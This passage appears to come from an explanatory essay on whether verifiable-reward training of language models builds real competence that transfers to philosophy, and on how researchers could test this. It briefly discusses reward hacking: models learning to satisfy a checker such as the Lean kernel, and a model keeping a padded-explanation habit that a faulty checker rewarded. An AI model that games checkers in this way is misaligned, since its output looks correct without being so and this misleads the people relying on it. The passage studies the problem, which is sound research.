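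Developers could try to fill the gap by rewarding whatever a judge model considers good philosophy. The essay predicts that this would pull the model towards the judge's existing opinions. Arunkumar and colleagues found that training with a judge model did no harm, but their judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and a program then calculated the score. Identifying good philosophy is much harder, and there is no exact score to measure the judge's mistakes against.

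### What transfer would show

The competence view is about competence in a particular domain, so a model's failure to transfer that competence to philosophy would not refute it. A good mathematician may be a poor philosopher and still know mathematics. There would be stronger evidence against the view if a model reliably proved theorems in Lean but could not produce sound proofs of similar theorems in prose. That would suggest that the model had learned how to write code that the kernel accepts rather than how to prove things.

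Successful transfer would be hard to explain on the checker-satisfaction view, since a model has no checker to satisfy on questions it was never rewarded for answering. Defenders of the view could reply that a procedure that wins acceptance on one task may happen to work on another. This is plausible for a few similar tasks, but the more varied the tasks, the more the procedure looks like a general ability to get things right. The checker-satisfaction view does predict transfer like the padded explanations, where the model kept a habit that a faulty checker had rewarded, even when the habit made its answers worse.

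If the combined-system view is right, a model will do worse without live checks, even on familiar kinds of problem. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same theorems with and without Lean. In philosophy, the nearest equivalent to a live check is criticism from other people, which is slow and often inconclusive. On this view, a model working alone on philosophy would have only the effects of past corrections to rely on, however good it was at mathematics.

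Testing any of this on open-ended questions requires a standard that played no part in training. Researchers can check forecasts by waiting for the events. For philosophy, the Substack essay suggests having trained philosophers judge whether a model noticed a trap in the question, weighed the alternatives and kept track of its uncertainty. It also recommends that companies keep copies of their models from before and after each kind of training for comparison. That comparison would be imperfect because developers often train a model to imitate reasoning traces from earlier RLVR-trained models, so a copy saved before any reinforcement learning may already show some effects of RLVR.
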